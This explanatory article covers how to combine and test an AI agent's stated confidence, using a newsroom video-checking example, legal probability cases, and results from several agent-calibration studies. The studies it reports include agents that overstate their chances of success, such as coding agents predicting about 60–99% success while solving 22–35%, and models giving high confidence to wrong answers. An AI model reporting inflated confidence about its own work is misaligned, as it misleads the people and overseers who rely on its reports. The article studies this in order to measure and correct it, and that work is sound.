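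A newsroom could test the layers on videos whose origins it has already established, switching off one layer at a time and counting wrong verdicts, referrals and searches. If the disproof layer cut wrong verdicts from 10% to 5%, a conventional comparison would need about 430 videos with the layer and another 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running both versions on the same videos would probably reduce that number.

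## Combining confidence over a chain of inferences

Suppose an agent has investigated the depot video and is 90% sure of each of the caption's four links: authenticity, place, date and cause. If the links are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, short of the 94.4% the newsroom needs.

If the agent doesn't know how the four links depend on each other, the probability that the caption is true could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Each link is 90% likely to hold, so it would fail in ten of 100 similar cases. If no two failures fell in the same case, 40 captions would be false and 60 true. If all the failures fell in the same ten cases, 90 would be true. The range narrows as the links become more probable. At 98.6% each, the caption is at least 94.4% likely to be true, however the links depend on each other.

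A chain of inferences can be no more likely to hold than its weakest link, which is 90% here. One of the three ways *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores an agent's run is by the lowest confidence the agent reported at any step, for which it cites a "Weakest Link Principle". A run of 50 steps at 99% each would score 99%, but if the steps were independent and all had to succeed, the run would succeed only 61% of the time.

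The weakest link is a better guide to where to search next. If an agent is 99% confident in each of three links and 80% confident in the cause, the product is 77.6%. Raising the cause to 90% would add 9.7 percentage points, while making one of the other links certain would add only 0.8.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Multiplication is exact even for dependent links if each probability assumes that the earlier links hold:

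$$P(A, B, C, D) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B) \times P(D \mid A, B, C),$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ if $A$ is true. Someone who posts a fake is probably careless about the place and date too, so a video that passes one check is more likely to pass the next. Say each link is 90% likely on its own but 96% likely if the earlier ones hold. The caption then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.96³, or 79.6%.

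The agent should therefore ask how likely the date is to be right if the video is authentic and shows the depot. If it has already lowered its confidence in the date because the place might be wrong, multiplying by its confidence in the place would count the same doubt twice.

Mistakes about the same photo tend to occur together. In 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked seven chatbots for the location, date and photographer of ten press photos. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) reports that only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. The chatbots did best on location and worst on the photographer, and those that got the location wrong often got the other two wrong as well. Grok saw "Venice Beach" on a T-shirt in a photo of floods in Valencia and decided that the floods were in Venice, Italy. Most of the chatbots mistook Pope Leo for an earlier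 pope, which led them to the wrong date and photographer.

Courts have convicted people on the basis of probabilities multiplied as if they were independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles. A mathematician multiplied the assumed frequencies of six features, including a beard and a moustache, and got a probability of 1 in 12 million. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because men with beards often have moustaches too.

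At Sally Clark's murder trial in Britain, a paediatrician testified that the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two deaths. But the same genes or surroundings could have put both babies at risk. If a first death raised the chance of a second to, say, 1 in 100, the chance of two deaths would be about 1 in 850,000. An appeal court later overturned her conviction.

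### A doubtful report of strong evidence

An agent often has only a report of the evidence it needs. Suppose a local reporter writes that the wreckage contains part of a drone. Such a part would be there 95% of the time if a drone caused the fire and 5% of the time if something else did, so the part itself has a likelihood ratio of 19. But the reporter may be mistaken.

David Schum, who spent decades studying how people reason from evidence, used the term cascaded inference for arguments that pass through uncertain steps like this one. Schum (2013), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, gives a formula for the likelihood ratio of a report that $E$ happened:

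$$\frac{P(E \mid H)(h-f) + f}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)(h-f) + f},$$

where $H$ is the claim, $h$ is the chance that the source reports $E$ if it happened, and $f$ is the chance that the source reports it if it didn't. If the reporter is right 90% of the time either way, $h$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.1, so the ratio is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.1}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.1} = \frac{0.86}{0.14} \approx 6.1.$$

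Starting from even odds, the report raises the probability of a drone to 86%, whereas the part itself would have raised it to 95%. The report's likelihood ratio is about 6.1, and it could never exceed $h/f$, which is 9, even if a drone part would settle the question. If the reporter only heard about the part from a firefighter who is also right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the ratio drops from 6.1 to 3.7.

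Doubt about the source weakens the evidence most when the reported event is rare. Suppose a recognisable part would survive only 1.9% of drone strikes and would be found after 0.1% of other fires. The part itself still has a likelihood ratio of 19, but the report of it has a ratio of only about 1.1, because most such reports would be mistakes. This assumes that the reporter is wrong one time in ten, however unusual the find. But hardly anyone would report a particular serial number by mistake, so the agent should estimate $f$ for the specific report, not for the source in general.

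A second witness to the same part adds less than the first, even if the two have never met. Together their reports are worth 15.4, not 6.1 squared (about 38), because they can only make the agent surer that the part exists, and the part itself is worth 19. Schum's example is the 1921 murder trial of Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti. One witness said he saw Sacco at the scene, and another reported seeing a man who "looked like" Sacco, which added nothing if the first witness was completely reliable.

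Several weak clues can be better than one strong one. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) points out that doubt about testimony limits how much a single strong clue can contribute but has little effect on many weak, independent ones. For example, a clue that is right 75% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 3, which falls only to 2.3 if the source reporting it is right 90% of the time. Three such clues from separate sources have a combined ratio of 12.7, while a single report from a source of that quality can't exceed 9.

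Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, found that people who weighed a large body of evidence in their heads counted redundant testimony twice and sometimes treated contradictory testimony as support. These inconsistencies disappeared when people assessed the individual steps of the argument instead. This suggests that an agent's harness should also have the agent assess each step separately.

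### The depot argument as a graph

The caption needs all four links, so each link that the agent adds to the list can only lower its probability. A second line of evidence for the same link normally raises it. A graph of the argument keeps the two apart:

```
The caption is true (all four links must hold)
|
|-- 1. The footage is authentic
|      <-- original file from the person who filmed it
|      <-- second video of the same fire
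|
|-- 2. It shows the depot
|      <-- tanks and rail siding match a satellite image
|      <-- second video of the same fire
|
|-- 3. It dates from 3 March
|      <-- search for older copies found none
|      <-- burn marks appear between 2 and 4 March
|
|-- 4. A drone caused the fire
       <-- drone part in the wreckage <-- reporter's article
       <-- radar record of a drone
```

The agent multiplies likelihood ratios to combine the evidence for a single link in the chain. Starting from even odds on the cause, the reporter's article, with a likelihood ratio of 6.1, and a radar record, with a ratio of 3, raise the odds to about 18 to 1, or a probability of 95%. The agent then multiplies the conditional probabilities of the links. If the other three links are also at 95%, the probability that the caption is correct is 81%.

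The second video appears twice because it supports two links. If it turns out to be fake, both links become weaker, so the agent can't treat them as independent.

Some evidence bears only on the reliability of other evidence. In the Sacco trial, a co-worker testified that several workers, including the witness who identified Sacco, had dived under a workbench when the shots were fired. If so, that witness couldn't have seen who fired them. Of the 395 items that Schum and Jay Kadane examined in the case, 231 were of this indirect kind. In the depot example, the reporter's past accuracy is also indirect evidence, so it belongs on the arrow between the article and the drone part.

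Schum notes that lawyers have an advantage here because the law lists the points they must prove. An investigating agent has to write its own list and may leave out a link in the chain of inferences.

### The conjunction problem

To win a civil case, a claimant usually has to show that each element of the claim is more likely than not. Suppose two independent elements each have a probability of 60%. Each meets the standard, but the probability that both are true is only 36%. In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used this conjunction problem to argue against interpreting legal standards of proof as ordinary probabilities. He proposed another kind of probability, in which a combined claim has as much support as its weakest part.

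One reply is to apply the standard to the whole claim. This removes the inconsistency but makes claims with many elements hard to prove. If a claim has five independent and equally probable elements, each needs a probability of about 87% for the whole claim to reach 50%.

Allen and Pardo (2023), in *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility*, argue that a different theory is replacing probability as the best account of legal proof. In this theory, courts decide which side's explanation is more plausible, so they don't need to multiply probabilities. *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism* replies that the conjunction problem affects this theory too, but doesn't seriously threaten the accuracy of either approach. Schwartz and Sober, in *The Conjunction Problem*, also consider it a theoretical problem of little practical consequence. Dependence between the elements makes the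 problem milder. If the same facts establish both elements, the probability of the whole claim in the example could be as high as 60%.

The newsroom should apply its standard to the whole caption, because its losses depend on whether the whole caption is true. If an editor instead required 94.4% for each link, a caption that depended on four independent links that each barely passed would have only about an 80% chance of being true, so the agent should refer the caption.

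### Calibrated steps and miscalibrated runs

Researchers who study agents often multiply the confidence an agent reports at each step to estimate the chance that the run will succeed. Lin and colleagues prove that this can fail even if the agent is perfectly calibrated at every step. Suppose a run has two steps, and both succeed if the same coin lands heads. The agent correctly reports 50% for each step, so the product is 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the same reports are still correct and the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

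The proof counts a step as successful if it achieves its immediate goal. A stricter definition would count it only if the run could still succeed afterwards, which rules out the second case. But the agent would then have to predict the rest of the run to judge a step, which is the problem it started with.

Multiplying confidences also magnifies overconfidence. If an agent reports 90% for each of four independent steps but is right 80% of the time, the product is 66%, while the actual chance that all four are right is 41%. Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated questions. Its calibration error was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single questions and between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains. In the only condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence about single questions distorted the product about ten times as much as the correlation did.

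Correlation matters more when each step builds on the last. Lin and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-9B carry out simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps. A step counted as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. To leave overconfidence out of the comparison, they multiplied the actual success rates of the steps. The product for the first 20 steps was 49%, but 62% of runs got that far without a mistake. For all 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

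Positive correlation makes the product too low, while overconfidence makes it too high. The two errors can partly cancel, so a product that happens to match the success rate on one set of tasks may not match it on another.

### Retries and corrections

The product rule assumes that one failed step makes the whole run fail, but agents can often retry the step. A search that succeeds 70% of the time will succeed 91% of the time with one retry if the agent notices every failure, and about 80% of the time if it notices only half of them.

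An agent should multiply its confidence in each claim that its conclusion needs, not in every step in its log. If it multiplies over every step, a failed attempt and its retry both lower the product, even though the retry made success more likely. An agent that multiplied 95% for each of 24 searches would get 29%, whatever it had found. Suppose an agent picks the wrong depot, sees that the shadows don't fit, and then finds the right one. The conclusion doesn't depend on the first guess, so the agent should leave that guess out of the product.

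Recovering from a mistake doesn't guarantee success. In the ALFWorld runs where Qwen3.5-9B made a mistake, it got back to where it had been 60% of the time but completed the task only 10% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 63% and 8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the low completion rates to the steps the agents used undoing their mistakes. Harder tasks probably also led to more mistakes, which would make recovery look less useful than it is.

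### Multiplied confidence and the length of a run

Each time an agent multiplies in another confidence below 1, the product gets smaller, so long runs get low scores whatever the agent reports. If long runs also tend to fail, the product will seem to predict failure.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested this by replacing the confidence that GPT-5.1 reported at each step with random numbers between 0 and 1. It also tested a score of 1 divided by the number of steps. The table gives the AUROC for predicting which runs would succeed, as a range across three ways of prompting the agent. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and REAL is a set of simulated websites.

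| Score | ALFWorld | WebShop | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied confidence | 0.90–0.96 | 0.78–0.88 | 0.46–0.66 |
| Multiplied random numbers | 0.92–0.94 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.40–0.54 |
| 1 divided by the number of steps | 0.96–0.99 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.38–0.53 |

On ALFWorld, the reported confidence did no better than random numbers, and the number of steps did better than both. On WebShop, reported confidence added a little. On REAL, the number of steps was almost uninformative, and multiplied confidence was useful with only one of the three prompts.

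Matsnev's formula defines the score as a geometric mean, which would remove most of the effect of length, but the published errors don't fit that formula. On ALFWorld, the Brier scores for the random numbers are almost equal to the agent's success rates, which happens when nearly every confidence score is close to zero. Geometric means of random numbers would be around 0.37, so the results probably come from plain products.

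### Checking confidence during a run

A harness that might stop an agent or call in a person needs a good estimate of the agent's chance of success before the run ends. Lin and colleagues had agents report at every step how likely they were to complete the task, then compared these reports with the final result. Their measure, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), is the usual ECE calculated over all these checkpoints together.

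Pooling the checkpoints can hide errors. Suppose an agent always reports a 50% chance of success. At step 5, 60 of 100 runs will eventually succeed. At step 40, 15 of the 50 remaining runs will. The average success rate over the 150 checkpoints is 50%, so TC-ECE is zero. But the agent was 10 percentage points too pessimistic at step 5 and 20 points too optimistic at step 40.

The pattern was similar on ALFWorld, where both models were most overconfident when they had almost run out of steps. Qwen3.5-9B's reported confidence was 12 points too low on average over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B's was 30 points too high at the start and 83 at the end.

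Lin and colleagues also compared the reports with a simple formula that used only the step number. HotpotQA, the third row in the table, is a set of questions, and the agent had at most six steps to answer each one.

| Model and task | Measure | Reported chance of success | Multiplied step confidence | Step number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | AUROC | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| | TC-ECE | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
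| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | AUROC | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| | TC-ECE | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | AUROC | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| | TC-ECE | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The step number ranked runs well on ALFWorld because successful runs finished early and failing ones continued to the limit. Llama's confidence reports ranked them worse than chance, since it tended to be more confident in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, the agent's reports ranked runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference could be due to chance. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, the step number did no better than chance and the model's reports ranked runs clearly better, though the reported confidence was too high at every step. The ALFWorld results may not apply to frontier models, because none of the long runs used one.

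Training can make an agent's confidence informative about success beyond what step number and output length reveal. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict at each step whether the whole run would succeed. On recorded runs, AUROC rose from about 0.5 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, 0.72 on TextWorld (a set of text adventure games) and 0.85 on WebShop. A formula using only step number and output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained model on the first two. But after Hathidara removed the part of the model's confidence that these two measures could explain, the remainder still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with close to chance for the untrained model.

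*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) learns to estimate a single confidence from the record of a whole run, including the probabilities the model gave to its own words, rather than multiplying the confidences of individual steps. This can account for dependence between steps, but it requires earlier runs with known outcomes, which are scarce for open questions.

When Hathidara's agent acted on its own in ALFWorld, its confidence indicated from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was less reliable for distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Such confidence would help a newsroom choose which videos to give the agent, but would be less useful for deciding which of two conflicting investigations of the same video to believe.

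## Testing and correcting an agent's stated confidence

A newsroom can test an agent's stated confidence on videos whose origins the newsroom already knows. It should run the agent on each video with the same prompt, tools and budget as in real work, and save the stated confidence before anyone grades the answer. If the agent reports confidence in words, the newsroom should decide in advance what number each phrase stands for.

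Old videos are an imperfect test. Fact-checkers have often written about them, so an agent could find the published answer and seem better calibrated than it is. The harness can reduce this problem by hiding pages that appeared after the newsroom first saw the video. The test would still leave out videos that the newsroom never managed to trace, which were probably harder.

A small test can make a well-calibrated agent look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent gives 80% confidence in each answer. If the tester groups the answers in tens, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 10 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. With groups of 100, the average gap is about 3 points.

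Showing that an agent meets a high standard also takes many cases. To be 95% sure that at least 94.4% of the captions an agent confirms are true, the newsroom has to check 52 confirmed captions and find no errors, or 83 and find only one. Repeated runs on the same videos provide less evidence than runs on new videos. If an agent answers 41 questions three times each and gets 80% right, the margin of error is about 7 points if the runs are independent, but 12 points if the three runs on each question always agree.

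The tester should also split the results by difficulty and run length. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard videos, an agent that always reports 80% confidence will look calibrated if it is right on 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones.

### Coding agents that expected to succeed

Programming tasks suit this kind of test because automated checks show whether the work succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 100 such tasks. A second copy of each model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success before the attempt, after reading the finished fix, or after looking for bugs in it.

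| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before the attempt | Predicted after reading the fix | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All three models were far too optimistic. Using each model's overall success rate as the confidence for every task would have given Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' own estimates did worse, scoring 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 at best.

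Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates when a run was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. But it fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed as in runs that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful runs. A harness that stopped a run whenever confidence dropped would therefore have stopped runs that were going to succeed as well as runs that were going to fail. Gemini may be a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the run, but with only 22 successes this could be chance.

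Asking the reviewer to look for bugs sometimes exposed a real fault. One fix added a missing field to a list, and the ordinary reviewer gave the fix an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the field out of the output and gave the fix a 25% chance, and the fix did fail. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

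For GPT, however, looking for bugs lowered confidence by 11 points on fixes that worked and 12 points on fixes that didn't, so it only made the model more pessimistic. Simply recalibrating the ordinary reviewer's estimates did better, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30. Kaddour and colleagues don't mention checking the recalibration on separate tasks, so 0.01 probably understates the error. Looking for bugs lowered Gemini's confidence by 18 points on failed fixes and 5 on working ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. That suggests these reviewers learned something from the search, although neither difference was statistically significant.

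One hundred tasks were enough to show overconfidence of 34 points or more, but too few to show which estimate best separated success from failure. Claude's AUROC was 0.64 before the attempt (95% interval 0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after it read the fix (0.42 to 0.67).

Agreement between models didn't help much either. Before attempting the tasks, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of them, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

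### Search and confidence in wrong answers

An agent's tools may affect its confidence as well as its accuracy. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a model without tools, the same model prompted to use a tool, and a version trained to use the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a program that runs code for mathematics. The table shows average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong.

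| Questions | Tool | Without tool | With prompt | With training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search engine nearly always returns something. The model may then treat having searched as a reason to trust its answer.

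The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The experiment paired search with factual questions and code with mathematics, so the subject may account for part of the difference. Without training, the model was also bad at using code. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63% to 49% when prompted to use code, so it may have become less confident because it was using code poorly. Even after training, it gave its wrong mathematical answers at least 87% confidence.

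The model had only 3 billion parameters, and Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how the effect changes with size. They cite BrowseComp and another web-browsing test, in which agents with search had larger calibration errors than models without it. This supports the result for search but not the one for code.

If the explanation is right, an agent checking the depot video should benefit from tests that can visibly fail. Calculating the sun's position can show that the caption's date is wrong, but a search for "drone hits depot" will probably return something that seems to support the caption.

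### Six models in a data room

More recent models still differ widely in calibration. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six of them 41 questions about a synthetic collection of finance and insurance documents. A typical question might require the agent to find which version of an investment mandate applied on a certain date, then whether a clause in it allowed a purchase. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full collection.

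| Model | Correct with relevant documents only | Correct with full collection | Average confidence of answers at 90% or more, full collection | Share of those answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 79% | 98% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89% | 80% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87% | 74% | 94% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 67% | 99% | 80% |
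| Muse Spark 1.2 | 83% | 74% | 97% | 78% |

When Fable, GLM and Qwen gave at least 90% confidence, they were close to calibrated. Sol, Gemini and Muse Spark were overconfident by 17 to 19 points. When given only the relevant documents, Sol gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence, averaging 98%, but got 83% right.

Accuracy was also lower on questions designed to need more linked look-ups. With the full collection, the models correctly answered 92% to 100% of questions designed to need two look-ups and 38% to 71% of those designed to need five. Sol's accuracy fell from 100% to 67%, although 118 of its 123 answers had at least 90% confidence. Sánchez didn't verify that every question needed its intended number of look-ups.

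When a model used up its search budget, the harness forced it to answer. Sol got 88% of its voluntary answers right but only 44% of its forced ones. Reaching the limit was therefore a useful warning that an answer might be wrong, and a harness can record it without asking the model anything.

The grader searched each answer for the expected text, so it could reject a correct answer because of its format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". The models were therefore probably somewhat more accurate, and less overconfident, than the table suggests. Under a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers with at least 80% confidence fell from 72% to about 50%.

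A later review found that two questions were faulty. Answers to a third were marked correct only if they included a detail that the question didn't call for. Only three of the six models ever included it, which made the others look worse. Without the two faulty questions, only Qwen and Gemini were clearly less accurate with the full collection. The audit is good evidence that high-confidence errors persist in recent models, but Sánchez warns against using it to rank them.

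### Correcting confidence with past answers

The simplest correction replaces the agent's stated confidence with the accuracy of its past answers at similar confidence. It needs only a set of graded answers, so it works even when nobody outside the developer can see or change the model. Here are Qwen3.8-Max's results from the data room in two groups:

| Stated confidence | Relevant documents only | Full collection | Average stated confidence, full collection |
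|---|---|---|---|
| Below 90% | 7 of 18 right (39%) | 20 of 47 right (43%) | 71% |
| 90% or more | 100 of 105 right (95%) | 71 of 76 right (93%) | 94% |

A tester who has only the results with the relevant documents would report 39% whenever Qwen's stated confidence is below 90%, and 95% otherwise. On the full collection, where actual accuracy for the two groups was 43% and 93%, this correction cuts the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 11 points to 2.5. It works even though Qwen's overall accuracy fell from 87% to 74%, because more of its answers had a stated confidence below 90%. New questions would be a harder test, since both sets of results use the same 41 questions.

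With so few answers, corrections for narrower confidence ranges would be unreliable. When Qwen stated 80% to 89% confidence, it got 5 of 13 answers right (38%) with the relevant documents and 14 of 24 (58%) with the full collection. A correction based on the first result would have been 20 points too low for the second.

The same method is less useful for Sol. Every Sol answer would get 83% confidence, which is close to Sol's 79% accuracy on the full collection but doesn't show which answers to trust. If all the real questions had five look-ups, 83% would be about 16 points too high.

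Another approach, Platt scaling, fits a smooth formula instead of using groups:

$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = a\,\log\frac{c}{1-c} + b,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence, $c'$ is the corrected one, and the tester chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit past outcomes. This is the recalibration that did well for GPT on the programming tasks. Temperature scaling is a simpler version without the shift $b$. If $a$ is a half, for example, a confidence of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, becomes odds of about 4.4 to 1, or 81%.

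Without the shift, the formula can pull a confidence towards 50% but never past it, so it is a poor correction for an agent that says 95% and is right 10% of the time. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DualStake*, applied temperature scaling to a search agent on eight sets of questions. The average ECE fell from 0.52 to 0.15, which was lower than with their own method. But ECE on individual sets ranged from 0.02 to 0.40, and was highest on a set where the agent got only 11% of questions right. AUROC averaged 0.54, close to chance. On nearly every set the Brier score was about 0.25, which is what an agent gets by always saying 50%, so the scaling had probably removed most of the differences in confidence between answers.

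### Using the whole run

A correction can also use the steps before the answer. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* does this with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which calculates 48 figures from the probabilities that a model gave to its own words. These include how much the probabilities changed from one step to the next, how unstable they were within a step, and how high they were in the first and last steps. The method also uses the number and length of the steps. A simple formula then combines the figures into a single confidence score. Fitting the formula takes a few hundred graded runs and access to the word probabilities, which not every provider offers.

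Compared with the agent's stated confidence, the method cut ECE from 0.45 to 0.10 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.71 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, ECE fell further, from 0.66 to 0.03, but AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. Most of the improvement on that test probably came from the method learning that the agent usually failed. Figures from the first and last steps were most often the strongest predictors, but no single figure was best for every task.

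### When the task changes

A correction fitted to one kind of task can fail on another. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* fitted its formula to the short factual questions in SimpleQA and applied it to other datasets. On HotpotQA, the ECE was 0.07 to 0.11, about as good as fitting the formula to HotpotQA itself. On the GPQA science questions, it was 0.30 to 0.44, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for a formula fitted to GPQA. A formula fitted to the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro had an ECE of about 0.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, even though the two cover similar subjects. This may be because their answers take different forms.

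Fitting the formula to a mixture of tasks may help. One version was fitted to seven sets of questions and then tested on GAIA, a separate set of tasks for general-purpose assistants. Its ECE was 0.12, slightly better than the 0.14 of a formula fitted to GAIA. It was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.65 compared with 0.69.

Even a modest change in accuracy can matter near a threshold. When Fable had only the relevant documents, 94.8% of its answers at 90% confidence or more were right. That is just above the newsroom's 94.4% threshold, so accepting such an answer has a slightly lower expected loss than a referral (0.46 units compared with 0.5). With the full collection, only 88.9% were right, which raises the expected loss to 1.0. The difference could be due to chance, but a newsroom that had tested Fable only on relevant documents would have had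 no warning of it.

A correction also depends on what share of the claims in the test were true. Suppose an agent gives 90% confidence to 80% of true captions and 10% of false ones. If half the captions in the test are true, 89% of the captions it rates at 90% will be true, so it will look well calibrated. If only one caption in ten is true in real work, that share falls to 47%.

If the newsroom knows roughly what share of incoming captions are true, it can correct for this by treating the agent's "90%" as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 and applying Bayes' rule. The correction doesn't help if the false captions have also become harder to detect, so someone should keep grading a random sample of real cases and repeat the full test whenever the model, prompt or tools change.

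### Training an agent to report honest confidence

Developers can also train the model itself, using a reward that is highest when the model reports its true chance of being right. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Hathidara uses 1 minus the Brier score. If the true chance is $p$ and the model reports $c$, the expected reward is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence $c$, and it is zero when $c$ equals $p$. If the true chance is 70%, the model's expected score is 0.79 for stating 70%, 0.75 for stating 90% and 0.70 for stating 100%.

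Combining this reward with one for correct answers can lower accuracy. If a right answer earns 1 point and the Brier score is subtracted from every answer's reward, an answer given with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong. A model that has a 10% chance of being right and reports 10% confidence earns only 0.01 points on average, so it gains little by trying hard questions. When Xuan and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model this way, ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy also fell, from 43% to 22%. But Xu and colleagues used the same reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, and its average accuracy hardly changed.

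Xuan and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every right answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0, whatever the confidence. With this scoring, accuracy on Natural Questions was 45% and ECE was 0.30. On a question set not used in training, ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19. The remaining error is large, and the experiments covered only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and questions with short, checkable answers.

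A step can be sensible even if the attempt later fails. Hathidara therefore has the agent attempt each training task six times, labels every step with the final result of its attempt, and scores the agent's confidence at that step against the label. This method needs many tasks with a clear success or failure, which are easy to arrange in a text game but hard when investigating fires of unknown cause.

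On the simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, this training cut ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Failed runs last longer, so only 6% of steps belonged to successful runs, and an agent that always said 6% would have had an ECE near zero. More usefully, among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that belonged to successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Training the agent only to state its confidence in the right format produced no such gain.

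Including a reward for confidence in training seemed to matter more than the reward's exact formula. In tests on a simulated online shop, six confidence rewards, some of which weren't proper scoring rules, gave AUROC values between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training on the task alone. But AUROC measures only whether an agent tends to give higher confidence to its successes than to its failures, so these results don't show that all six rewards would produce accurate percentages.

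To study when to ask a research agent for its confidence, Xu and colleagues asked once after the last search and again after the answer. Before calibration training, one 7-billion-parameter model had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39 after the search and 0.52 after the answer. Altering the model's internal state at the first confidence report shifted the second report about five times as much as altering it at the end of the answer. The second report therefore largely repeats the first, and a harness shouldn't count them as separate estimates.

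Their training method, DualStake, treats both reports as bets. The agent gains a reward equal to its stated confidence if the answer is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong. Across eight sets of questions, the method lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.52 to 0.18 and raised average AUROC from 0.55 to 0.71, with no loss of accuracy. When the bet applied only to the report after the search, ECE was 0.46.

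Strictly speaking, this bet doesn't reward an agent for stating its true confidence. An agent with a 70% chance of being right expects to win 0.4 times its stake, so it does best by staking as much as it can. The method limits how far the agent can exaggerate by counting any confidence above 90% as 90% and any below 10% as 10%. It did well in these tests, but a newsroom that needs 94.4% confidence would have to recalibrate the reported figures before using them.

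### Confidence in each claim of a report

A long report needs more than one confidence figure, because some of its claims may be much better supported than others. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that splits a topic into narrow questions, researches each one and gives its confidence in each answer. A writing model then turns the answers into a report. The narrow questions are useful because, unlike a whole report, many of them have answers that someone can check.

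On a set of difficult research questions, the agent's calibration error was 0.34 on a normalised scale, slightly better than the 0.36 of Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of the models it was compared with. In a second test, which graded finished reports on 100 research tasks for qualities such as depth and readability, the agent came 12th out of 20 systems. Neither test measured whether the confidence figures in those reports were calibrated, or whether readers trusted the reports more.

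Yuan and colleagues also say that their confidence figure reflects how well the evidence supports a conclusion, not directly how likely the conclusion is to be right. One of their examples shows why the figure needs checking even as a measure of evidence. An agent researching the principles of the investor Duan Yongping gave a confidence of 3, apparently out of 10, after its first search. It then opened a page that only repeated a summary it had already seen in the search results, and its confidence rose to 8. Its confidence fell to 5 after another search returned many of the same pages.

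A newsroom could test an agent's confidence figures by having people check a random sample of claims from finished reports. The sample should come from many reports, since claims in the same report often share a source.

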